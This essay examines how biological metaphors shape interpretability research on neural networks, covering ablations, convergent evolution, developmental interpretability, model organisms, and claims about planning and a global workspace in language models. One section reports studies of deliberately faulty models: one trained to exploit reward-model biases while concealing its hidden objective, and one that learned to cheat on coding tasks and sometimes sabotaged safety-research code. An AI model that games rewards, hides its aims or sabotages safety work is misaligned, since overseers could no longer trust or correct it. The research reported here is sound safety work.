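| None | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a network needs part A or part B to do a job, and either is enough. Switching off just one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that can do the job may find A alone or B alone, depending on where the search begins. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help choose between them, because the two are equally simple.

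Geneticists face the same problem. In the operon experiments of Jacob and his colleagues, breaking one of a bacterium's two repressor genes had no effect. Anyone who knew only this result might have concluded that the cell didn't need a repressor. Jonas and Kording point out that in brains, too, other regions may take over the work of an injured one.

Parallel paths are common in language models. Lindsey and colleagues found several in almost every prompt they examined, including the Dallas one. When other paths make up for an ablated part, researchers call this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. An injured brain is only partly comparable, because it may change its connections over weeks, while a trained network's weights stay fixed during an ablation. The other paths either do the same job already or respond differently because removing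 the part changed their input.

Ablation can also mislead. Many of the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game probably do something that all programs need, so removing one reveals little about any particular game. The 1,565 whose removal made no difference may include some that the games don't use while starting and others that have a backup. Removing one transistor at a time can't distinguish between these two kinds.

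Testing parts in pairs would reveal a single backup, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, and thirty million features form about 450 trillion. Testing pairs would also miss a function with two backups.

The last two rows of the table suggest a better approach, which is to give a component the value it would take on a different input. Setting A to 1, its value on the other input, changes the output when the input is 0. This shows that A has an influence even though the network can work without it. Exchanging Texas for California works in much the same way, because the team took the California features from a run in which the model was naturally using them. This explains how the swap could reveal an intermediate step despite the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. It is obvious which values to exchange in a toy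 network, but in a large one, where different paths may matter on different prompts, nobody knows in advance which exchanges will separate the competing explanations.

### Advantages that biologists lack

Interpretability researchers can reply that they are much better equipped than biologists to avoid these mistakes, because they can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and build the controls they need. A programmer can randomise a network's weights with a few lines of code, whereas no neuroscientist can grow a brain with normal anatomy and random connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point and adds that the controls take little compute. Controls for methods that analyse a finished network don't require training a new one, and several of the null models take no more compute than running the network once.

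Jonas and Kording also had complete access, so the advantage of access depends on how researchers use it. The attribution graph method uses exact repetition well. The Dallas and Oakland prompts differ by one word, and each intervention changes only what the researchers choose to change. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free version of the method for models with public weights, so other laboratories can repeat such experiments or try to refute their results.

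The method makes less use of the weights. A graph describes one prompt, much as a brain recording describes one moment of behaviour, whereas the weights are the same for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features directly, without any prompt. Many of the strongest connections seemed meaningless, often because they joined features that are never active at the same time, so reading a weight was not enough to tell whether it mattered. The connections made more sense when the team considered only the features involved in addition, or emphasised features that are often active together.

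Interpretability experiments have the clearest room for improvement in their controls. In 2025, Heap and colleagues still had to argue for routine comparisons with random networks, although researchers had used them to test other interpretability methods for years. Jonas and Kording recommended another kind of control, trying a method first on a system whose workings are already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests attribution graphs this way. Such tests are difficult in biology because scientists rarely have a complex system they fully understand, but interpretability researchers can choose a simple mechanism or build one by hand.

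Lesion experiments suit scientists who have few animals and can't put back what they cut out. Researchers studying a neural network can switch a part off, double its activity or give it the value it had on a thousand other prompts, and then do the same to a hundred random networks. They can also test whether they can predict the effects of a change, which is harder than finding that a part matters. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that, ideally, they could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. By their own measurements, their predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

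## Evolution, development and model organisms: how the metaphor supplies a story of origins

Ablations and swaps can show what a part of a finished network does, but not how it came to be there. Biologists explain the origin of body parts through evolution, by which a species acquires them, and development, by which each animal grows them. Interpretability researchers have compared training to both. If training resembles evolution, separately trained networks might arrive at the same features, and if it resembles the growth of an embryo, a single network should pass through recognisable stages.

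### Convergent evolution

In a 2021 note, Olah illustrated universality with dolphins and bats, which evolved echolocation independently. He also noted that the comparison is loose. Echolocation is an ability, and two networks trained to classify photographs can, unsurprisingly, both classify them. Universality concerns what is inside the networks, so he thought it was closer to two species independently evolving to make the same chemical. If the networks also compute a feature with the same circuit, that is more like the same mutation happening twice.

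Networks can match at one of these levels and differ at the next. For example, networks with different pairs of weights made the same predictions when their two inputs were equal.

Biologists also have to distinguish convergence from inheritance. A bat's wing and a human arm contain the same bones because a common ancestor had them, so the similarity is poor evidence that flying and throwing require the same skeleton. Networks that start from separate random weights inherit nothing from each other, but engineers copy one another's designs and often train on the same photographs. Design matters a great deal, as Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 showed, so a feature that appears in ten similar networks may result more from their shared design than from the task. Comparing a network with something nobody designed would better test whether the task produces the feature.

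### A detector in networks and in mice

*High-low frequency detectors* are the best candidate so far. Spatial frequency measures how finely detailed a pattern is, so the feathers on a hummingbird's head have a higher spatial frequency than a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of a small region is finely detailed and the other side is not. The researchers had not expected to find them. The previous layer contains one group of neurons for fine texture and another for coarse texture. Each detector adds the fine-texture group's activity on one side and subtracts it on the other, and does the opposite with the coarse-texture group.

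Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help find boundaries. Similar detectors exist in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. A network trained on a substantially different set of pictures also has some candidates. The article speculated that frequency detection might be "commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems".

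Five years later, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a similar finding in mice, using a looped procedure.

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images.
2. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between prediction and response was 0.71 after an adjustment for noise.
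3. For each neuron, they had a program create twenty images that differed as much as possible, but that should each produce at least 85% of the neuron's strongest response. What the twenty images share is what the neuron needs, and what varies is what it ignores.
4. The next day they showed these images to the same mice.

For many neurons, one part of the image had to contain a particular pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture, which tended to have the higher spatial frequency. In tests on 500 neurons from eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response each neuron gave to its best image, somewhat less than predicted. Andreas Tolias, one of the neuroscientists, said in a University of Göttingen announcement that an animal needs exactly this kind of signal to separate an object from its background.

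Ding and colleagues present their search as data-driven, designed to find what a neuron ignores without assuming it in advance, so they do not appear to have been looking for the detectors found in InceptionV1. In one respect this makes the agreement more impressive, since a search for one particular feature is more likely to turn up doubtful examples of it.

The match isn't exact. The detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture in general, while each mouse neuron prefers a particular texture and requires a specific pattern beside it. Some of the similarity might also have come from the method. The stand-in for each mouse neuron was itself a convolutional network, like InceptionV1, and the photographs came from ImageNet, the collection used to train InceptionV1. The test on live animals resolves most of this concern, because the real neurons responded too. The team also tried the method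 on simulated neurons with known behaviour and recovered the right answer.

The result supports the idea that some features are natural solutions to the problem of seeing. Sharp objects often stand in front of smooth or blurred backgrounds, so a change in detail is useful evidence of an edge for any system that learns from such scenes. "Convergent evolution" is a good name for this kind of agreement, but the explanation depends on the images and the task rather than on evolution.

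*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses a 2024 hypothesis that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation, because only one representation fits a rich enough sample of reality. Its proponents speculated that the brain's visual representations are another example. Mineault finds the idea appealing but notes that a good deal of later work disputes it.

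### Circuits in competition

In the convergent evolution metaphor, whole networks are like species. Another metaphor, which some researchers call circuit Darwinism, describes circuits within a single network as competing to survive training. Olah's version compares features to competing genes or species.

A very small model shows that something like this does happen. Suppose that a network has to predict a signal that is either +1 or −1. It has two detectors. One reports the signal exactly, and the other is wrong by 0.5, upwards or downwards at random. The prediction is *a* times the first report plus *b* times the second. If the loss is half the average squared error, each step of gradient descent makes these changes, where 0.25 is the average square of the second detector's mistakes:

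change in *a* = η × (1 − *a* − *b*)

change in *b* = η × (1 − *a* − *b* − 0.25*b*)

Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.4.

| Training step | Weight of the exact detector (*a*) | Weight of the noisy detector (*b*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At first both detectors' weights grow, because the error is large and either detector can reduce it. Once the total is close to 1, little error remains, and the noisy detector's mistakes begin to add more error than its signal removes. Its weight then shrinks, and the exact detector's weight grows to make up the difference. Someone watching the two weights might easily say that one circuit had driven the other out.

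The same table can also be described another way. If the two detectors and their weights form one circuit, then no circuit died. That circuit reached nearly full strength within five steps, and its internal mix improved over the rest of training. Both accounts use the same numbers and differ only in where one circuit ends and another begins.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* while trying to reconcile circuits with gradient descent. The author first thought of circuits as units of selection, some of which might even protect themselves from gradient descent, and treated where one circuit stopped as a detail to formalise later. By the end of the essay, the author saw such details as the real source of the confusion. Circuit Darwinism makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment,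 and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. The essay proposes working backwards, by looking for parts of a network that training keeps or discards together and treating those as circuits.

This criticism is fair, but it applies less to Darwin's own theory. Biologists also argue about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, but they can count organisms without settling that argument, because an organism has its own body and leaves offspring. Circuits don't reproduce, so there is nothing to count until somebody has decided where each one begins and ends.

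Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the evolution of human abilities is not a guide to how AI abilities will grow. The animals of one generation may together take billions of learning steps during their lives, but nearly all of this learning is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits remains. A network keeps the result of every training step and builds on it.

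| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Consequence for circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The frequency of traits in a population | The weights of one network | A circuit "survives" only in the sense that its weights stay large |
| Source of novelty | Random mutations, which organisms then try out | A calculated direction for every weight | No rival circuits have to exist beforehand |
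| What counts as success | Reproduction of the whole organism | Each weight's own effect on the loss | A useless part gains nothing from sitting beside a useful one |
| What remains of earlier learning | Little, apart from what the young learn from others | The accumulated result of all earlier steps | Complex circuits can form within a single run |

The metaphor is apt in one respect, because strong paths through a multilayer network grow faster during training than weak ones, much as a common gene leaves more new copies than a rare one. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the product of the others. If a path consists of two weights of 0.1, each changes a tenth as fast as it would if both were 1. Chance differences in the starting weights can therefore decide which of two equally good circuits a network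 ends up using.

### Why the history of training matters

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary mechanistic interpretability to studying the anatomy of a mature organism. Developmental interpretability is closer to embryology. Researchers save copies of a network at many points during training, called checkpoints, and apply probes or circuit analysis to each. They ask when a mechanism appeared, what came before it, and whether it arrived gradually or suddenly, rather than how the network computes an answer.

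The machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra gave the best-known argument for studying how networks develop during training in a 2023 essay, "Interpretability Creationism". She began with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans admired the host birds for their hospitality until naturalists considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved and saw that the hosts were being fooled. Saphra thought that researchers who look only at a finished network make the same kind of mistake when they find a structure, think of a possible use for it, and conclude that this use is why the network has it.

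Her argument fits findings on class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of image. When Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, accuracy often held up and sometimes improved. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues later found that class-selective neurons appear within the first few passes through the training data, and that networks depend on them much more then than later in training. Some of these neurons may therefore be vestigial, like a whale's hip bones.

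The whale's hips also show that a part's history doesn't establish what the part does now. An anatomist can discover that a whale doesn't walk without knowing about its ancestors, and a researcher can discover that a network doesn't need a neuron by switching it off. The history explains why the part exists at all. Mistakes of the kind Saphra describes are therefore most likely when researchers move from what a part does to why training produced it. Explanations of what happened during training can be wrong in the same way if nobody checks them against the checkpoints.

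Saphra compared training to evolution, and the review compared it to embryonic development. Each comparison fits only in part. Training resembles development because it changes one individual over time. But it is more like evolution in that a network starts with random weights and gets most of its structure from the data, whereas an embryo starts with a genome that evolution has already shaped.

### A serpent with a spacing fin

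*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest use of the embryo comparison. It studies a very small language model with three million parameters and two attention layers, each made up of eight parts called heads. The model has no ordinary neurons. The aim was to see how the heads divided up the work as training progressed.

Their basic measurement comes from physics. They consider many small random changes to the model's weights and ask how two quantities vary together. One is the change in the model's overall loss that results from altering a single head. The other is the loss on one particular token, minus the average loss. The susceptibility of the token to that head is

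χ = −Cov(change in overall loss due to the head, loss on the token − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If changes that spoil the head's work also make this token harder to predict, χ is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. If they make it easier to predict, χ is positive, and the head was probably holding it back.

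Each token in its context therefore gets a list of sixteen numbers, one per head. Biologists who study embryos make the same kind of list for each cell, recording how active each gene is. They often plot these lists with UMAP, a program that places cells with similar lists close together on a flat map. Wang and colleagues used UMAP the same way at four points in training, with tokens in place of cells and heads in place of genes.

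The final map looks like a long, thin animal and is called the rainbow serpent because its tokens are coloured by type. At one end are tokens that most heads help to predict, and at the other are tokens that most heads suppress. At step 9,000 the colours are still jumbled. By step 17,500 they form stripes, and the serpent is thicker from "back" to "belly". Earlier studies of the same model had shown that the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, develops during this period. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit makes "cat" more likely to follow a later "the". The repeated phrases are on the serpent's belly.

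Because a known circuit had left a visible trace in the map, the team looked for other large changes there. They found a group of spaces and line breaks that separated from the body and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". Most of these tokens follow a run of other spaces, and the runs get longer towards the edge of the fin. The model therefore seems to distinguish spaces by how many spaces come before them, a behaviour nobody had noticed. The team can't yet explain how it does this.

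Training the model three more times from different starting points produced strikingly similar maps. The same division of labour recurred, but with different heads doing the jobs, so universality held at one of Olah's levels but not at the next.

The biological comparison helped shape the experiment. UMAP has been a standard tool for studying gene activity, and the team followed embryologists in using it. They also borrowed a method from genomics for finding groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. The comparison made a real contribution, but the measurement came from physics, and any researcher with thousands of lists of sixteen numbers might have thought of mapping them.

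The comparison with embryos did not predict what the map would show, such as the spacing fin or when the induction circuit would appear. The serpent is long because a single direction accounts for about 95% of the variation between tokens at the end of training and about 99% near the start. The "cells" in the "body plan" are pieces of text that the researchers chose, and its "back" and "belly" are directions on a chart, so it is not a plan of the network. An embryo's cells divide and turn into tissues, but here the text stays the same while the model's response to it changes.

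The borrowed tool, UMAP, can distort large distances, and Wang and colleagues cited a critique of its use in genomics. They restricted their claims to large-scale patterns and checked that the young fin stayed separate under a different UMAP setting. They also acknowledged that the fin is probably due in part to how their model splits text, which makes separate spaces unusually common.

Another study tested a prediction from developmental biology. Kittens whose vision is obstructed during a certain period early in life still see poorly after the obstruction is removed. To find out whether neural networks have such critical periods too, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto blurred the training images for a while and then restored them. Blurring early in training caused lasting damage to accuracy, and the damage depended on when the blurring began and how long it lasted. Turning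 the images upside down for the same period caused no lasting damage. The animal research had suggested an experiment with an uncertain result, which made this the sort of neutral analogy that Hesse thought most useful.

### What makes a model organism

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that scientists study to learn about other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term was in use before the US National Institutes of Health formally recognized it in 2000, and biologists still disagree about which species qualify. Mice are useful partly because scientists have already studied them extensively. A post titled *on model organisms 1* adds that, to the extent conclusions about mice carry over to humans, they do so because the two species share an ancestor and develop along similar pathways.

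AI safety researchers use "model organism" for a model that they have made faulty on purpose. Such a model is more like a mouse bred to develop tumours than like the mouse as a species. In March 2025 an Anthropic team led by Samuel Marks published a detailed example, "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives". The team invented 52 biases for a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. One bias was to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team trained a version of Claude on documents that described all the biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model and not just a set of habits.

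Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

A hidden objective that researchers deliberately train into a model may differ from one that a model acquires without anyone intending it. The relationship between the models is less of a concern, because researchers often make the faulty model from the same pretrained network as the product that people use, so the two are more closely related than any mouse is to a human. Medical researchers ask whether a mouse with a human disease has the same symptoms, whether the disease has the same cause, and whether the same treatments work. Marks and his colleagues could reproduce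 a symptom, but its cause was a set of documents that they had written. The teams could find those documents in the training data, but a fault that arose by accident might leave nothing so explicit.

Researchers can still draw some conclusions from faults they plant deliberately. These faults can prove that a kind of fault is possible and that it can persist through a particular kind of training. They also provide a known answer, which tests of interpretability tools usually lack, so researchers can check whether a tool has missed a planted objective. Passing such a test is useful evidence that the tool works, but the test may be easier than what the tool will face in practice.

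Researchers can strengthen the inference by making the origin of the fault more realistic. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour came from training much like the kind that produces commercial models. An even better test would be to use such a model to predict when the same fault will appear in an ordinary one, and then check whether it does.

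### Coutanche's objection

Neuroscientists have also started to call artificial networks model organisms, even when no fault has been deliberately built into them. A 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* described deep networks as "different model organisms" with visual abilities relevant to humans. Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objects to this usage in *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (The Transmitter, 2026). He thinks using the label for networks places them alongside mice, fruit flies and monkeys, and ignores how much the shared evolutionary history of living things can explain. He also warns that it could distort funding priorities. He does not object to using networks to study the brain, which researchers have done for decades.

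The worry about funding has a precedent within biology. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) found that the label "model organism" had come to influence what researchers studied. Competition for grants was pushing them to work on the favoured species, or to argue that whatever they studied was "in some sense" a model organism. If the label affected the choice between two animals, it could plausibly affect the choice between an animal and a computer program. This is a reason to watch how funders use the term, but it doesn't show that funding has already shifted.

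The best reply to the argument from ancestry is that we can expect two systems to be alike for reasons other than common descent. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, yet both have a lens that focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. Anyone who understood the optics of one could make good guesses about the other. Similarly, networks trained to recognise objects can predict the activity of neurons deep in the visual cortex, according to research that Mineault cites, even though no one designed them to imitate those neurons.

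The octopus also shows the limit of this reply. Its light-sensitive cells face the incoming light, while ours face away from it, with nerve fibres in front and a blind spot where the fibres leave the eye. Optics doesn't require either arrangement, so knowing which one eye had would not have helped to predict the other. A mouse's retina faces the same way as ours because both species inherited that arrangement. Shared ancestry makes similarities probable even in features that no task requires, and in ones that nobody has thought to ask about, whereas a shared task supports predictions only about what the task demands.

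Coutanche is therefore right that a network is not another mouse, and neuroscientists would lose little by giving up the name "model organism". In their study of two-part neurons in mice, Ding and colleagues did not rely on that inference. They called their artificial network a "digital twin" of the neurons it imitated, and trusted its predictions only after showing the images to the animals.

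## Function, planning and awareness: how the metaphor words the results

Words such as "function", "represents" and "plans" often determine how much an experiment seems to have shown, but they attract less attention than the name "model organism". Biologists argued bitterly over "function" in 2012 and 2013, when two groups gave very different figures for how much of the human genome has a function.

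The international ENCODE project set out to catalogue the working parts of human DNA. In September 2012, its members reported in *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome* that they could assign biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. They had tested 147 cell types for signs of activity, such as whether a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA or particular proteins attach to it. They counted a stretch as functional if it reliably showed such a sign in at least one cell type.

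Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 with *On the Immortality of Television Sets*. Like John Maynard Smith, they defined a part's function as the effect that natural selection favours. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and adds about 300 grams to a person's weight, but only pumping is its function. Similarly, a protein may attach to a stretch of DNA merely because a chance mutation has made that stretch resemble the protein's usual target. Selection removes harmful mutations, so useful sequences change more slowly. By this measure, selection protects less than 10% of the genome. They argued that if 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would have functions that no mutation could ever damage.

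The two figures measure different things, so both could be accurate. ENCODE's members had stated their definition, but the journal *Science* announced a "eulogy for junk DNA", which makes sense only if "functional" means useful to the organism. But the evolutionary measure can miss useful sequences that arose too recently to show the effects of selection. The biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting random DNA into a human cell and running ENCODE's tests on it as a control. The result would show how much activity to expect from DNA with no function, much as random networks provide a baseline in interpretability.

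### What a feature is "for"

A researcher who writes that a feature is "for" detecting dogs may mean any of three things.

| Meaning | Evidence it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The feature activates on dogs | A wide range of inputs, including things that resemble dogs | It may respond to a shape that dogs share with other things |
| The feature helps the network to recognise dogs | Interventions that change what the network says about dogs and little else | Another part may take over, or the intervention may do general damage |
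| Training kept the feature because it helped with dogs | Copies saved during training, or a new training run in which the feature can't help with dogs | The feature may be a leftover, or training may have kept it for a different reason |

ENCODE's tests correspond to the first meaning and Graur's to the third. Few interpretability papers offer evidence of the third kind, but some training methods make it easier to obtain. Mutations gradually spoil DNA that selection does not protect, and a procedure called weight decay does something similar to a network by shrinking every weight slightly at each step:

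*w*(new) = *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w* + λ*w*)

Here λ sets the strength of the decay. If a weight has no effect on the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is zero and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.001, the weight loses more than 99% of its size in 5,000 steps. Without weight decay, it can stay where it started. A weight that has settled at a nonzero value must satisfy ∂*L*/∂*w* = −λ*w*, so moving it closer to zero would raise the loss. The weight is therefore still useful on the training data, but this doesn't show what it is useful for. A dog detector, for example, might keep its weights because it also helps to recognise wolves.

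What "for" means also affects what counts as a mistake. A feature said to be "for" dogs might also activate on a wolf. If "for" means only that the feature activates on dogs, the description of the feature was wrong. If it means that training kept the feature because it recognised dogs, the feature's response to the wolf is the error.

### Readable but unused

Researchers often write that a network "encodes" or "represents" a property when a probe can read the property from its activations. Both verbs suggest that the network uses the property, which a probe can't show.

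Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read from a model's activations with what the model uses to write rhyming couplets. They gave language models a first line, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. They then trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of it. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing, and studied models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

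In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the words just after it. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, and at that distance in ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. The activations at the line break therefore contained information about the coming rhyme.

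Ma and Rui tested whether the models used it by running each model on a line with a different rhyme, copying the activation at the line break into the original run, and checking whether the second line followed the other rhyme. It did in up to 63% of trials with Gemma-3-27B, but the rate was close to zero with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, whichever layer they changed. Those two models did switch rhymes when they replaced the activation at the last word of the first line.

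A likely explanation is that the line break picks up information from the word before it, whether or not any later step uses that information. Qwen and Llama can get the rhyme directly from "fright" when it is needed, so a second copy is unnecessary. The figure for Gemma is also uncertain, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui use separate terms for the two findings. They call information that a probe can read a "planning-compatible representation", and they reserve "causally active planning site" for a place where changing the information changes the rhyme.

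### What "planning" adds to the rhyming poem

The claim that Ma and Rui were examining became well known in 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected the model to improvise and look for a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

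The team then suppressed both candidates at the line break and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have selected a word in advance, or their tool may have had no feature for the word.

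These experiments show that information about a possible last word was present early and affected which word the model wrote. "Planning" suggests more, because a poet who plans a line chooses an ending, writes towards it, and may give it up if no good line leads there. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses part of this idea to define planning. A model plans only if the same representation helps cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, they have features for "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a", and removing these features changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

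*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. The position of the steering matters. If researchers alter the activations at "fright" itself, even a model that improvises will produce a different rhyme, because the word it has to rhyme with will have changed.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to meeting the stricter definition. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it answered with a line ending in "the coming fight". The researchers could already read "fight" from its activations at the start of that line. When they swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the intervention changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. But neither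 this poem nor the one about the rabbit shows that a model weighed two endings against each other. In the rabbit poem, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which might mean only that both were likely.

### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

The soldier's couplet was one of many experiments that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic based on global workspace theory, an account of conscious thought that goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A driver on a familiar road can steer for miles without thinking about it, but if a warning light comes on, the driver can mention it, worry about it and decide to stop. According to the theory, this is because the warning has entered a small shared workspace, which makes its contents available to all the processors at once.

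Philosophers call this availability access consciousness, and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. The theory's supporters often test for access by asking people what they noticed, so the team first looked for information that Claude could report.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

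*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or any later one. They averaged over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores form a short list that a person can read.

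The averaging separates what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say from what it happens to cause on one prompt. In an invented example, a push in one direction changes the score for "soccer" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on three prompts, and the score for "Tuesday" by 3, −1 and −2. The averages are 0.6 and 0, so the lens connects this direction with "soccer", even though its largest single effect was on "Tuesday".

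This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. The team uses the term "J-space" for the patterns that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The team then tested five properties that researchers associate with conscious access.

| Property | Example of a test | Result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
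|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then exchange "soccer" for "rugby" before it answers | It reported rugby. In tests on many categories, exchanging the J-space part of a concept put the new answer among the top five in 59% of trials, against 5% for the rest of the concept |
| Deliberate control | Ask it to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers |
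| Reasoning | Exchange "spider" for "ant" when it has to give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and similar exchanges worked on 70% of 50 prompts |
| Flexible use | Exchange "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent | All three answers changed, but exchanges of this kind worked in only 76 of 192 trials |
| Selectivity | Exchange "Spanish" for "French" while it works on a Spanish passage | Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it continued the passage in Spanish |

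The Spanish experiment is also relevant to what it means to represent something. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four kinds of task. Exchanging it changed the answers when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had hardly any effect when the model had to continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. Whether a model uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the task, even when a researcher can read that information in every task.

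In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

### What the theory contributed

The evidence that a borrowed theory led to experiments is unusually good here. The five properties come from research on consciousness, and the team had searched for representations using only the first. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, read drafts of the paper and suggested further tests. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they note which results came after they had written their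 first version.

One suggestion concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information is supposed to enter the workspace. The team blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and slowly varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country and then switched abruptly to those for the other.

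Another test came from psychology. The model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country's direction from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name that country, but when the model had to name a different one, it wrongly named the implied country about five times as often. The comparison with the brain led to results that nobody knew in advance, which is what Hesse thought a neutral analogy should do.

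Some of the findings, however, didn't require the theory. Janiak and others, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, had earlier blended inputs and found similarly sharp boundaries in the middle layers. Other researchers had read the unstated intermediate answer to a two-step question from a model's activations and altered it. Under the theory, such results were listed together and some were given new names, such as "ignition".

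Those names may also have influenced how the team read its results. The team calls tasks the model can still do without the J-space "automatic", and suggests that automatic processing in a language model could even be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space can't be false. The team acknowledges that it has no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space. With such predictions, experiments could refute the distinction.

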